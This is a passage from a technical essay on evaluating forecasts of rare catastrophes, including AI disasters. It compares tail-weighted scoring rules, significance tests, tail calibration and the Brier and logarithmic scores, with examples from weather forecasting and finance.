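which shows how far into the forecast's own tail the outcome fell. If the shape of the tail is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They tried this on a million simulated outcomes, about 25,000 of which were above the cut-off. Three forecasts with the same mean and variance were about equally well calibrated on the chance of exceeding the cut-off. The new check showed that one had too thin a tail and another too fat a tail. Like the conditional likelihood score, the check does not depend on the overall probability of the tail, so Allen and colleagues recommend using it together with an ordinary calibration check for that probability.

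### Forecasts that are a single number

Lerch and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to emphasize extreme outcomes when the forecast is a single number. Taggart found one. The evaluator first has to specify which number is wanted, such as the mean of the forecaster's distribution, and then use a scoring function that is consistent for it. This means that reporting the requested number gives the best expected score, as squared error does for the mean. Taggart splits squared error at a cut-off a into an upper and a lower part, each of which is consistent for the mean. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is

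| Case | Upper part of (x − y)² |
|---|---|
| Forecast and outcome both above a | (x − y)² |
| Only the outcome above a (a miss) | (y − a)² |
| Only the forecast above a (a false alarm) | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |
| Neither above a | 0 |

This method also puts the weight on thresholds. Each of many hypothetical users acts if the forecast exceeds their own threshold, and regrets the decision if that threshold lies between the forecast and the outcome. When the regret is proportional to the distance between the threshold and the outcome, adding it up over all thresholds gives squared error, and adding it up only over thresholds above *a* gives the upper part. The weather agency with two rainfall systems could therefore score every hour, with *a* set at 20 mm, and distorting system B's forecasts would not improve its expected score.

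Taggart tested the split on 10,000 simulated outcomes. System A was more accurate when the outcome was below 10, and system B when it was above 10. Their mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, did not differ significantly. With a cut-off at 10, the lower part of the error was 0.61 for A and 2.65 for B, and the upper part was 3.53 for A and 1.36 for B. These two large differences nearly cancelled in the ordinary squared error. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) cites a real case in which a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

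This solution is of limited use for rare catastrophes. If the forecaster's mean is below the cut-off, every report below the cut-off gets the same expected score. A 2% chance of 800 million deaths adds only 16 million to the mean. With a cut-off at 800 million, a forecaster who believed there was such a chance and reported 16 million would score no better than one who reported zero.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested Taggart's score on AI weather models and found another problem, which is that it penalizes false alarms more than misses. With a cut-off at 20 mm, a forecast of 15 mm followed by 25 mm of rain gets a penalty of 25, while a forecast of 25 mm followed by 15 mm gets 75. The ratio is always three to one when the forecast and outcome are equally far from the cut-off on opposite sides. Biegert and colleagues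 caution that this ratio follows from the mathematics and does not represent anyone's losses. Where missing a disaster is worse than a false alarm, the score may not match what users need.

One study compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73% of heat records, but only 29% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. When the scoring covered only records that actually occurred, the physics-based model generally came first. Under Taggart's score, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally came first.

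So the choice of score decided the winner, even though the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration. The result under Taggart's score is also not neutral, because developers typically train AI weather models to minimize squared or absolute error, and squared error rewards forecasts of the mean, whereas the physics-based model produces one possible course of the weather. To avoid this mismatch, Biegert and colleagues also used a method from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which converts each model's single numbers into calibrated probability distributions and then computes the threshold-weighted CRPS. Neither kind of model won consistently. This method measures only how good the forecasts could be after recalibration, and Biegert and colleagues say that how best to score single-number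 forecasts of extremes is still an open question. Asking for probabilities is much better where possible.

### Who should choose the weight, and when

The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper for every fixed weight function, so properness can't determine which one to use. The best way to choose is by the decisions the forecasts are supposed to inform. Diks and colleagues suggest taking the cut-off from existing policy, such as an inflation target or a limit on a portfolio's losses. *Weighted scoringRules* suggests weights that reflect the impact of the weather or the levels at which weather services issue warnings. For AI risk, those who would act on the forecasts, such as regulators or insurers, are the natural people to choose the weights, and they may well need different weights from each other.

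The scale used to weight thresholds matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to every threshold from 1 million to 8 billion deaths. Thresholds above 1 billion then make up almost 88% of the total weight, so the score mostly reflects forecasts of near-extinction. If the weight is instead proportional to 1/z, where z is the threshold, every tenfold increase in deaths counts equally, and thresholds above 1 billion make up about 23%. Both weightings give proper scores, but they could easily rank forecasters differently.

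Gneiting and Ranjan also offer a version that weights quantiles, for example the top 5% of each forecast distribution. It is also proper, but Holzmann and Klar note that the region it evaluates depends on the forecast. An alarmed forecaster's top 5% might start at 100 million deaths and a relaxed forecaster's at 1,000, so the score would not compare them on the same disasters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2023) provides an asymmetric score for evaluators who care more about errors in one direction, with a weighted version for the tails.

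Forecasters should not choose the weight, because the choice can decide which of them ranks first. In Taggart's simulation, A's developers would ask for a weight below 10 and B's for a weight above 10. An evaluator who chooses the weight after seeing the outcomes can also decide the ranking. Worse, an evaluator who sets a cut-off only after a disaster, and publishes nothing after a quiet year, is again judging forecasters on disasters alone, whatever the formula.

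Honesty gives the best expected score under every fixed weight, so forecasters have an incentive to be honest even if they don't know the weight. An evaluator could therefore fix the weight at the start and keep it secret until the end. Publishing it at the start is usually better, because forecasters can then focus on the outcomes that matter most.

If there is no policy basis for a cut-off, Diks and colleagues propose deriving one from the data. The evaluator should then use data from before the forecasts begin, because a cut-off at the top 10% of the outcomes under evaluation depends on those outcomes. Biegert and colleagues used observations from 1979 to 2017 to define a record for each place and month, then scored forecasts for 2022, so the weather of 2022 could not affect the cut-offs.

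## What tail-weighted scores cannot establish

A threshold-weighted score gives forecasters no reason to misreport, whichever weight the evaluator fixes in advance. But the evaluator may still need far more data than anyone has to tell which forecaster is better. Statisticians disagree about whether weighting the tail helps identify the better one.

### Testing whether two forecasters differ

The standard tool is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Two forecasters answer the same n questions, and the evaluator computes their average scores, A and B, and then

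t = √n (A − B) / s

where s estimates the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences in score, with an adjustment if successive differences are correlated. If the forecasters are equally good, t roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the average Brier scores differ by 0.02 and s is 0.1. With 100 questions t is 2, which is just enough to call the difference significant. With 25 questions it is 1, which could easily be luck.

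The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power. Weighting the tail would help if it increased the power.

### Why the center of the distribution matters

Lerch and colleagues repeated a simulation by Diks and colleagues that seemed to favor weighting. The outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. One forecaster reports that distribution, and the other reports a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. The weighted scores count only outcomes below a cut-off in the left tail, and the simulation draws enough outcomes that five are expected to fall below it. A cut-off at −1.64 therefore requires about 100 outcomes, and one at −2.5 requires about 800.

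Tests with weighted scores picked the right forecast more often as the cut-off became more extreme, but the sample was also growing. On the same samples, the unweighted logarithmic score was competitive with the weighted scores, and in a one-sided version of the test it had much higher power than they did at extreme cut-offs.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933 explains this. Suppose the data come from one of two known densities, f₀ or f₁. The most powerful test with a given false-alarm rate adds up log f₁(y) − log f₀(y) over the outcomes and chooses f₁ if the total is above a fixed value. This total is the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores. The Diebold-Mariano test with the logarithmic score uses the same total and differs only in estimating the critical value from the data, so it comes close to the most powerful test when one of the two forecasts is true.

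Ignoring the center of the distribution can discard most of the evidence about which forecast is right. Ordinary outcomes also help distinguish the forecasts, because the scaled t density is 23% higher than the normal density at zero and lower between about 0.7 and 2.5. On average, each outcome adds about 0.025 to the normal forecast's lead in logarithmic score, but only about 0.003 under the censored likelihood score with a cut-off at −2.5, so the evaluator loses about seven eighths of the evidence.

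The US economic data show a similar loss. Under the unweighted scores, the flexible model's lead over the simple one had a p-value (the chance of a gap this large between equally good forecasters) of 0.06 or less in every comparison except the logarithmic score for growth four quarters ahead, where it was 0.37. When the scores weighted only the tail, the evidence was generally weaker, even where the lead was larger. For current-quarter inflation, the lead in CRPS grew from 14% to about 31%, but a few extreme quarters could easily have produced the increase.

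### An empty tail favors whoever plays it down

The Neyman-Pearson argument assumes that one forecast is exactly true, which is unrealistic. Lerch and colleagues therefore also compared two wrong forecasts on samples of 100 outcomes. The true distribution was normal on the left and had a heavy tail on the right. One forecast was the standard normal, and the other was an equal mixture of the standard normal and the true distribution. Every proper score gives the mixture an expected score at least as good as the standard normal's.

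Yet as the cut-off rose, tests with weighted scores stopped favoring the mixture. With the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score, they increasingly favored the normal forecast instead. This happened because often no outcome fell in the tail. With a cut-off at 4, there is a 44% chance that none of the 100 outcomes exceeds it. Both scores then depend only on the forecasts, and the forecast that gives the tail less probability gets the better score. Weighting did seem to help when the truth was normal and the competing forecasts had heavier tails, but Lerch and colleagues suspect that this had the same cause, since the better forecast there also had the lighter tail.

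*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) analyzes this problem for forecasts of ranges, extreme quantiles and average losses in the tail. The difference between two such forecasts' scores is known in advance unless the outcome falls beyond at least one of the forecasts. The effective sample size is therefore the number of such outcomes, not the total number.

In one of Coelho's simulations, two forecasters gave ranges that were supposed to contain each of 250 outcomes with 99% probability. One forecaster's ranges were too narrow and the other's were wider, by amounts that made their expected scores equal. The Diebold-Mariano test was supposed to wrongly favor the narrow forecaster 2.5% of the time, but the actual rate was 12% with normal data and 18.6% with heavier-tailed data. The rate of errors in favor of the wider ranges never exceeded 2.8% in any setting. The narrow forecaster gains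 a little on most outcomes and loses a lot on a few, so it can look reliably better when the sample contains too few of the large losses.

The error rate was more than double its intended level whenever the narrow forecaster's expected number of misses was below 25. Standard small-sample corrections barely changed this. A bootstrap version, which finds the critical values by resampling the data, kept the rate at or below 3.6% except in the smallest sample, where it was 6.4%.

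Coelho found the same tendency in forecasts of losses on seven stock indices. In windows of 250 trading days, 18.4% of the significant results that favored the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favored the more cautious model.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in a given worst fraction of cases. On the days when one forecaster predicts a smaller expected shortfall than another, an evaluator can use data to show that this forecaster was worse, but cannot show that they were better without an assumption about how large losses can get. A tiny probability of an enormous loss could reverse the ranking and would probably leave no trace in the sample. For the same reason, an evaluator cannot conclude from a run of mild AI incidents that the forecaster who expects milder disasters is right without assuming some limit on the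 damage. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but that limit is so high that it probably helps very little.

Extreme losses can also make the test unreliable when the tail does contain observations. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) explains that the test's usual justification requires score differences with finite variance. This requirement may not hold when outcomes are heavy-tailed, because forecast errors can then be heavy-tailed too.

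### When weighting does help

Holzmann and Klar reply that the Neyman-Pearson argument is about identifying which of two complete distributions produced the data, whereas an evaluator who cares only about extremes wants to know which forecast is right in the tail. For this purpose, a forecast that is good there and poor elsewhere is as useful as one that is good everywhere.

If we treat all distributions that agree within the region of interest as equivalent, the censored likelihood score gives a more powerful test than any other score that ignores how a forecast spreads probability outside the region. This test also has the highest worst-case power of all tests with the same false-alarm rate. The proof covers independent outcomes and one-sided tests, a simpler setting than most real forecasting.

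One of their simulations shows what an unweighted score can miss. The true distribution is standard normal. One forecast has too heavy a left tail but is exactly right for positive values, and the other has the opposite fault. The two are equally wrong overall. With 100 outcomes, the unweighted scores favored the first forecast about as often as chance would. The censored score, with the weight on high values, favored it much more often, which is correct for anyone who cares only about the right tail.

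Holzmann and Klar compared two models of the daily returns of Deutsche Bank shares, only one of which allowed gains and losses to have differently shaped distributions. The models were practically tied on the unweighted logarithmic score, with a test statistic of 0.39 in favor of the symmetric model. The asymmetric model did better on the censored score for losses of more than 1%, with a statistic of 2.38. The example shows that a forecaster can be better in one region without being better overall. But it is hardly evidence about rare events, because losses of more than 1% occurred on 30% of the days, or about 450 times.

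### Which case AI risk resembles

Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem closer to Holzmann and Klar's case. No published forecast is likely to be exactly true, and people who use these forecasts care little whether the forecaster was right about minor incidents. A forecaster could also easily be good at predicting one and bad at predicting the other. But even the best weighted test needs outcomes in the tail, and none has reached the panel's threshold of 800 million deaths. For now, a score that put all its weight on such outcomes would favor whoever gave them the lowest probability.

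The argument for including ordinary outcomes depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen. If large disasters are scaled-up versions of small incidents, a forecaster who correctly predicts how often small incidents occur, and how quickly they grow, probably understands something about the large ones. Ignoring the small incidents would waste most of the evidence. If a catastrophe would instead require something that small incidents don't involve, such as AI systems gaining lasting control over governments, skill at predicting small incidents may be very weak evidence of skill at predicting the catastrophe.

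People disagree about which of these is more likely, and no scoring rule can settle it. Publishing both weighted and unweighted scores would at least show whether the ranking of forecasters depends on the answer.

### Tails that scores barely distinguish

More data would help with all of these problems, but no practical amount is enough to detect some differences between forecasts. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

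The proof is short. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, so that far enough out, H gives extreme outcomes any multiple of the probability that G gives them. A forecaster reports the mixture M = λH + (1 − λ)G, where λ is small. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when G is true. Since the score is proper, G cannot beat M when M is true, and M cannot beat H when H is true. Together, these two facts imply

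S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ / (1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

If the expected scores are finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, but the mixture has the heavier tail for every λ > 0.

Suppose yearly damage from AI incidents follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 billion. A forecaster reports a mixture that gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to a heavy-tailed one with the same mean, under which damage exceeds z billion dollars with probability 1/(1 + z)². The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.5, and the mixture's is worse by about 0.00000003. Yet the mixture overstates the probability of damage above $20 billion by a factor of 1,100. If the mixture were true instead, a forecaster who reported the exponential distribution would understate that probability by the same factor and receive the same negligible CRPS penalty.

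Weighted scores are proper too, so they have the same limitation, which also affects forecasts of the worst possible outcome. For example, adding a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI kills everyone to a forecast could raise its worst case from a million deaths to eight billion, but may hardly change its expected score.

The theorem is about how the tail behaves in the limit, so forecasts of specific catastrophes can still be scored. The probability of more than 800 million deaths, for example, is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast, for which the Brier score is strictly proper. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves suggest that high quantiles and expected shortfall are easier to assess, and *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) gives a strictly proper score for the whole distribution beyond a fixed quantile. Even with a strictly proper score, though, the difference in expected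 score between a correct forecast and a wrong one can be far too small to measure.

Using many scores at once does not solve the problem either, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024). If every forecast with too heavy a tail scores worse than the true distribution by at least some fixed amount on at least one proper score in a collection, the collection must also contain scores that penalize too light a tail without limit. Such a collection could separate right tails from wrong ones but could not rank forecasters whose tails are all somewhat wrong, which evaluators usually need to do.

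### Checking the tail for calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking tail calibration separately. They set a high threshold and test whether outcomes exceed it as often as forecast, and whether the outcomes above it are as large as forecast.

The first check is the occurrence ratio, which is the number of outcomes above the threshold divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. If the forecaster gave a 2% chance in each of 1,000 forecasts and 40 outcomes exceeded the threshold, the ratio is 2, and the forecaster understated the danger by half. The second check is the severity check described earlier, which measures how far each outcome fell into the forecast's own tail. A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both checks in the limit as the threshold rises toward the highest possible outcome.

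Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, and a good average score doesn't either. Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 European weather stations. Two statistical corrections of the same weather model had almost the same CRPS, and the one based on a logistic distribution was about 1% better. But its tails were much too light. The other, based on a distribution designed for extremes, was far better calibrated in the tail. An evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen the wrong model for flood warnings. (Developers can also train models to avoid this fault, by adding a penalty for poor tail calibration as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) does.)

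Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not prove skill, because a forecaster who always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes is also tail calibrated. Errors can also cancel out. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives extreme outcomes 1.5 times their true probability half the time and 0.5 times the rest of the time, and is still tail calibrated. Grouping the forecasts by what the forecaster knew can reveal such errors, but each group then needs enough extreme outcomes of its own.

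Testing forecasts of extremes requires many extreme outcomes. The rainfall study used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, which leave roughly 2,400, 800 and 400 outcomes. Even with that many, the better model failed a test of severity at the two lower thresholds and narrowly failed a test of occurrence at the highest. Those tests also treat the outcomes as independent, although nearby stations often record the same storm. Chance alone can move the occurrence ratio by about 20% in either direction when 100 exceedances are expected, and by about 60% when 10 are expected. With only 10 exceedances, the usual test of severity detects an error only if the observed and forecast distributions differ by about 41 percentage points at some level.

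An evaluator cannot run the severity check on AI disasters at the panel's threshold because there are too few incidents. The evaluator could use a much lower threshold, where there are enough, but a forecast that passes there can still be badly wrong about more extreme outcomes. In the damage example, the exponential distribution and the mixture assign probabilities to damage above $5 billion that differ by less than 1%, but their probabilities for damage above $20 billion differ by a factor of 1,100.

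## Telling a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast

Yes-or-no questions avoid the worst problems with scoring tails, but scores still barely separate forecasters who disagree about a rare event. A 1% chance of catastrophe is ten times a 0.1% chance, and that difference could easily determine whether a government or an insurer should act.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance is 1%. The expected Brier score of the forecaster who says 0.1% is then worse than that of the forecaster who says 1% by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The difference in expected logarithmic score is

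0.01 log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

Logarithmic scores also measure evidence, because the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the outcomes were under one set of forecasts than under the other. A ratio of 20 to 1 is fairly strong evidence, and its logarithm is about 3.0. At an expected difference of 0.014 per question, reaching that level takes 213 independent questions about events that each have a 1% chance.

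| True chance | Wrong forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.0204 | 147 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 213 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 445 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 | 2,135 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% is 123 times the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it is only about 1.5 times as large.

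The figure of 213 is optimistic because the evidence depends heavily on a few rare events. Each question that passes without an event shifts the likelihood ratio by about 1% toward the forecaster who said 0.1%, and each event shifts it tenfold the other way. After 213 questions, there is a 12% chance that no event has occurred, in which case the evidence favors the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. The ratio passes 20 to 1 in the right direction only if at least three events occur, which has a 36% chance. Even with 500 questions, the chance of evidence that strong is about 74%.

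If the true event rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 questions produce no event, and the forecaster who said 0.1% then scores better under both the logarithmic and Brier scores. A single event would reverse that result. In longer records the two scores can disagree, because one event offsets 254 questions without an event under the logarithmic score but only 180 under the Brier score. After 213 questions, the Brier score ranks the 0.1% forecaster first 37% of the time, compared with 12% for the logarithmic score.

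The likelihood ratio also assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. The Diebold-Mariano test doesn't, but its expected statistic reaches 1.96, the threshold for two-sided significance at the 5% level, only after about 1,000 questions with the logarithmic score and 1,900 with the Brier score.

Ordinary tournaments are much easier to judge. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) splits a forecaster's score into a penalty for wrong probabilities and a luck term that averages out as questions accumulate. In an example from *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), a forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points has about a 75% chance of beating one whose probabilities are off by 20. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0175 per question, more than 200 times the 0.000081 difference between forecasts of 1% and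 0.1%.

Questions about AI disasters are also unlikely to be independent, because one failure in a widely used model could settle dozens of them at once. If questions came in groups of ten that always had the same answer, 213 questions would provide about as much evidence as 21 independent ones.

### Which decisions a score counts

Whether a difference of 0.000081 is negligible depends on who uses the forecast. Suppose someone can take a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L. Acting makes sense if the probability of the event is above C/L, which we can call c. They lose L − C more than necessary if they don't act and the event happens, and they waste C if they act and it doesn't. Dividing these regrets by L gives 1 − c and c.

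A user who trusts a forecast p acts if their threshold is below p. Adding up the regrets of users with every possible threshold, with a weight w(c) on each, gives

S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens, and

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc if it does not.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that practically every proper score for yes-or-no events has this form, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to at least 1966. The score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, (1 − p)² and p². The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score, −log p and −log(1 − p).

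Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% lead to different decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between those numbers. If the true chance is 1%, acting saves such a user, with threshold c, 0.01 − c on average, as a fraction of the loss. Adding up these savings gives 0.000081 with the Brier score's constant weight of 2, and 0.014 with the logarithmic weight. The Brier figure is tiny partly because the score gives little weight to these users, who take up less than 1% of the range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5%, the logarithmic weight is 201, about 100 times the Brier weight.

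Mistaking a 1% chance for a 0.1% chance can be expensive even in a single decision. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and a $500 million precaution would prevent it, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. Someone who believes the 0.1% forecast won't buy it, and if the true chance is 1%, they lose $500 million on average as a result. The Brier score gives precautions that cost up to $1 billion the same total weight as those that cost between $50 billion and $51 billion. That seems a poor fit for AI risk, where many of the precautions people debate, such as testing models before release, are cheap compared with a catastrophe.

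An evaluator can choose another weight. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) argues for asymmetric weights in medicine, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also builds on the link between proper scores and how bad each kind of error is. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) weights each threshold c in proportion to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), so making α small relative to β shifts weight toward low thresholds. But its example, with α = 2 and β = 4, would be a bad choice for catastrophes, because the weight peaks at a threshold of 25% and falls to zero at 0%. Thresholds near 0.5% get about a tenth of the weight they would get if all thresholds counted equally.

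A weight of 1/√c (α = ½, β = 1) suits rare events better. Saying 40% instead of 50% then incurs about 11 times the penalty of saying 0.1% instead of 1%. This ratio lies between the Brier and logarithmic ratios, and the worst possible score is 4/3.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions. They oppose penalizing underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates because they think improper rules would damage forecasters' credibility, and they write that proper rules treat the two errors symmetrically. This is true of the Brier score, but the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% when the true probability is 1% about twice as heavily as the reverse. An evaluator who worries more about underestimates can therefore put more weight on low thresholds and still give forecasters an incentive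 to be honest.

### The price of saying zero

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Karger and colleagues consider this an advantage for forecasting existential risk, because a forecaster can recover from the same mistake under the Brier score.

But an infinite penalty is hard to justify by the decisions at stake. Someone who believes a forecast of zero will refuse every precaution, including those that cost almost nothing. The logarithmic score's weight grows so fast as the cost of a precaution nears zero that these nearly free precautions make the total penalty infinite, although hardly any real precaution is that cheap. A single typing error could also ruin an otherwise excellent record.

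Wrongly resolved questions cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues note that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automated method has an error rate of 1–5%. They analyze a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a fraction η of the answers recorded wrongly. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters do better on this set if they keep every forecast between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). If 2% of the answers are wrong, the lower limit is about 3.8%.

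For rare events, such errors distort the Brier score too. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and 1% of all answers are wrong. About 1.1% of recorded answers will then be "yes", and a forecaster who says 1% will beat one who correctly says 0.1% under any strictly proper score. It is much easier to misjudge whether AI caused a particular blackout or market crash than whether a tenth of humanity has died. To compare small probabilities of AI-caused blackouts or crashes, evaluators need an error rate well below those probabilities.

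A floor on forecasts limits the penalty. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that if an evaluator moves every forecast into a fixed range before applying a strictly proper score, the result is still proper, though no longer strictly. With a floor of 0.01%, someone who forecasts zero gets a large but finite penalty of 9.2 if the event happens. The score can no longer distinguish zero from 0.01%, which is a reasonable loss if no one would consider a precaution that costs less than one ten-thousandth of the damage. For $100 billion in damage, that threshold is $10 million.

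### Rare questions in a mixed average

Paleka and colleagues show how far ordinary questions can outweigh rare ones in an average Brier score. In their example, 50 questions are like coin tosses and 50 are about events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates averages about 0.149. One who also predicts every rare-event question perfectly averages 0.125. One who instead improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better.

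Switching to the logarithmic score leaves the two forecasters nearly tied but doesn't change their order. If the second forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin tosses with calibrated forecasts of about 18% and 82%, their average logarithmic score is 0.338. The forecaster with perfect foresight on rare events gets a slightly worse 0.347. When the rare events have a 1% chance instead of 5%, perfect foresight on them improves the overall Brier score by only 0.005, a tenth of the improvement from modestly better forecasts on the coin tosses.

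Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. For catastrophes, it is probably more important to report results on rare questions separately, and to decide in advance which questions count as rare.

### How likely and how bad

A forecaster could answer every yes-or-no question correctly and still fail to predict the size of a disaster, which matters most. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) call yes-or-no bets "binaries" and exposures whose losses vary in size "vanilla", and warn that hedging vanilla exposures with binaries can be disastrous. Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about extreme risk, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been very accurate.

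Let X be the loss and K the threshold in a yes-or-no question. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from K upward.

The forecast gives only the first term. For a normal distribution, the second term becomes small relative to the first as K rises. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) shows that the whole expression is α/(α − 1) times the first term for a Pareto tail, where P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α) and α is above 1. With α = 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the whole expression is more than seven times the first term.

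In one of Taleb's examples, Morgan Stanley tried in 2007 to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate before prices started to fall. Its positions would have gained from a mild decline but lost heavily in a severe one.

The size of the loss also affects the threshold for acting. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would prevent a disaster that does at least $100 billion in damage. A user who assumes the loss will be $100 billion gets a threshold of 2% and doesn't act on a 1% forecast. But if damage has Taleb's Pareto tail, the average loss in such a disaster is about $725 billion. The threshold is then below 0.3%, and the same forecast justifies the precaution.

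The gap is smaller for the expert panel's question about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the average toll of such an event is at most ten times the threshold. It is about three times the threshold if we use the same Pareto tail and cut it off at 8 billion deaths.

Taleb and others later called the superforecasting program a "masquerade" that misapplied tournament methods to tail risk. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the program was never meant for tail risk. Its questions concerned events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from such methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows where the gains run out. They regard the two programs as complementary and say that the 2013 paper recognized this. Taleb, Richman and colleagues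 (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, read the 2013 paper as saying "the exact opposite".

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the value of forecasting skill with hypothetical curves. In these curves, superforecasters who catch half of the events that happen also raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where the event doesn't happen, compared with 31% for regular forecasters. Suppose this skill carried over fully to events with a 1% chance. In 10,000 cases, both groups would catch 50 of the 100 events, but superforecasters would raise about 1,600 false alarms and regular forecasters about 3,100. That is a real improvement, but only about 3% of the superforecasters' alarms would be correct.

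Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done differently if briefings in late 2019 had raised the probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both questions can be answered with the threshold representation, in which a change in probability helps those whose thresholds lie between the old number and the new one. There are probably far more pandemic precautions with thresholds between 1% and 10% than conflict precautions with thresholds between 15% and 17%.

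Taleb and colleagues are right that a record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show whether someone can predict the size of losses. They go too far when they write that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. In their own formula, the part of the expected loss that this probability leaves out is a sum of yes-or-no probabilities at higher thresholds. Forecasts at a few thresholds between 800 million and 8 billion deaths would give a decent estimate of the expected toll. But each higher threshold concerns a rarer event, so checking those forecasts takes even more questions. Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks call for full distributions and different scores.

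### What people mean by a small number

The calculations so far have assumed that forecasters report what they believe, but it is often unclear whether they have stable beliefs about tiny probabilities. Karger and colleagues describe how people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. This pattern has been known since the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s.

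In a public survey run with the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of various disasters by 2100. Their median forecasts were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten reference probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

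*The Improbability Scale* proposes stating a small probability p as −log₁₀ p, so that 1% is 2 and 0.1% is 3. On this scale, the change of format moved the AI answer from 1.7 to 7.5, which is less likely than being dealt a royal flush in five cards (5.8). That shift is almost six times the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

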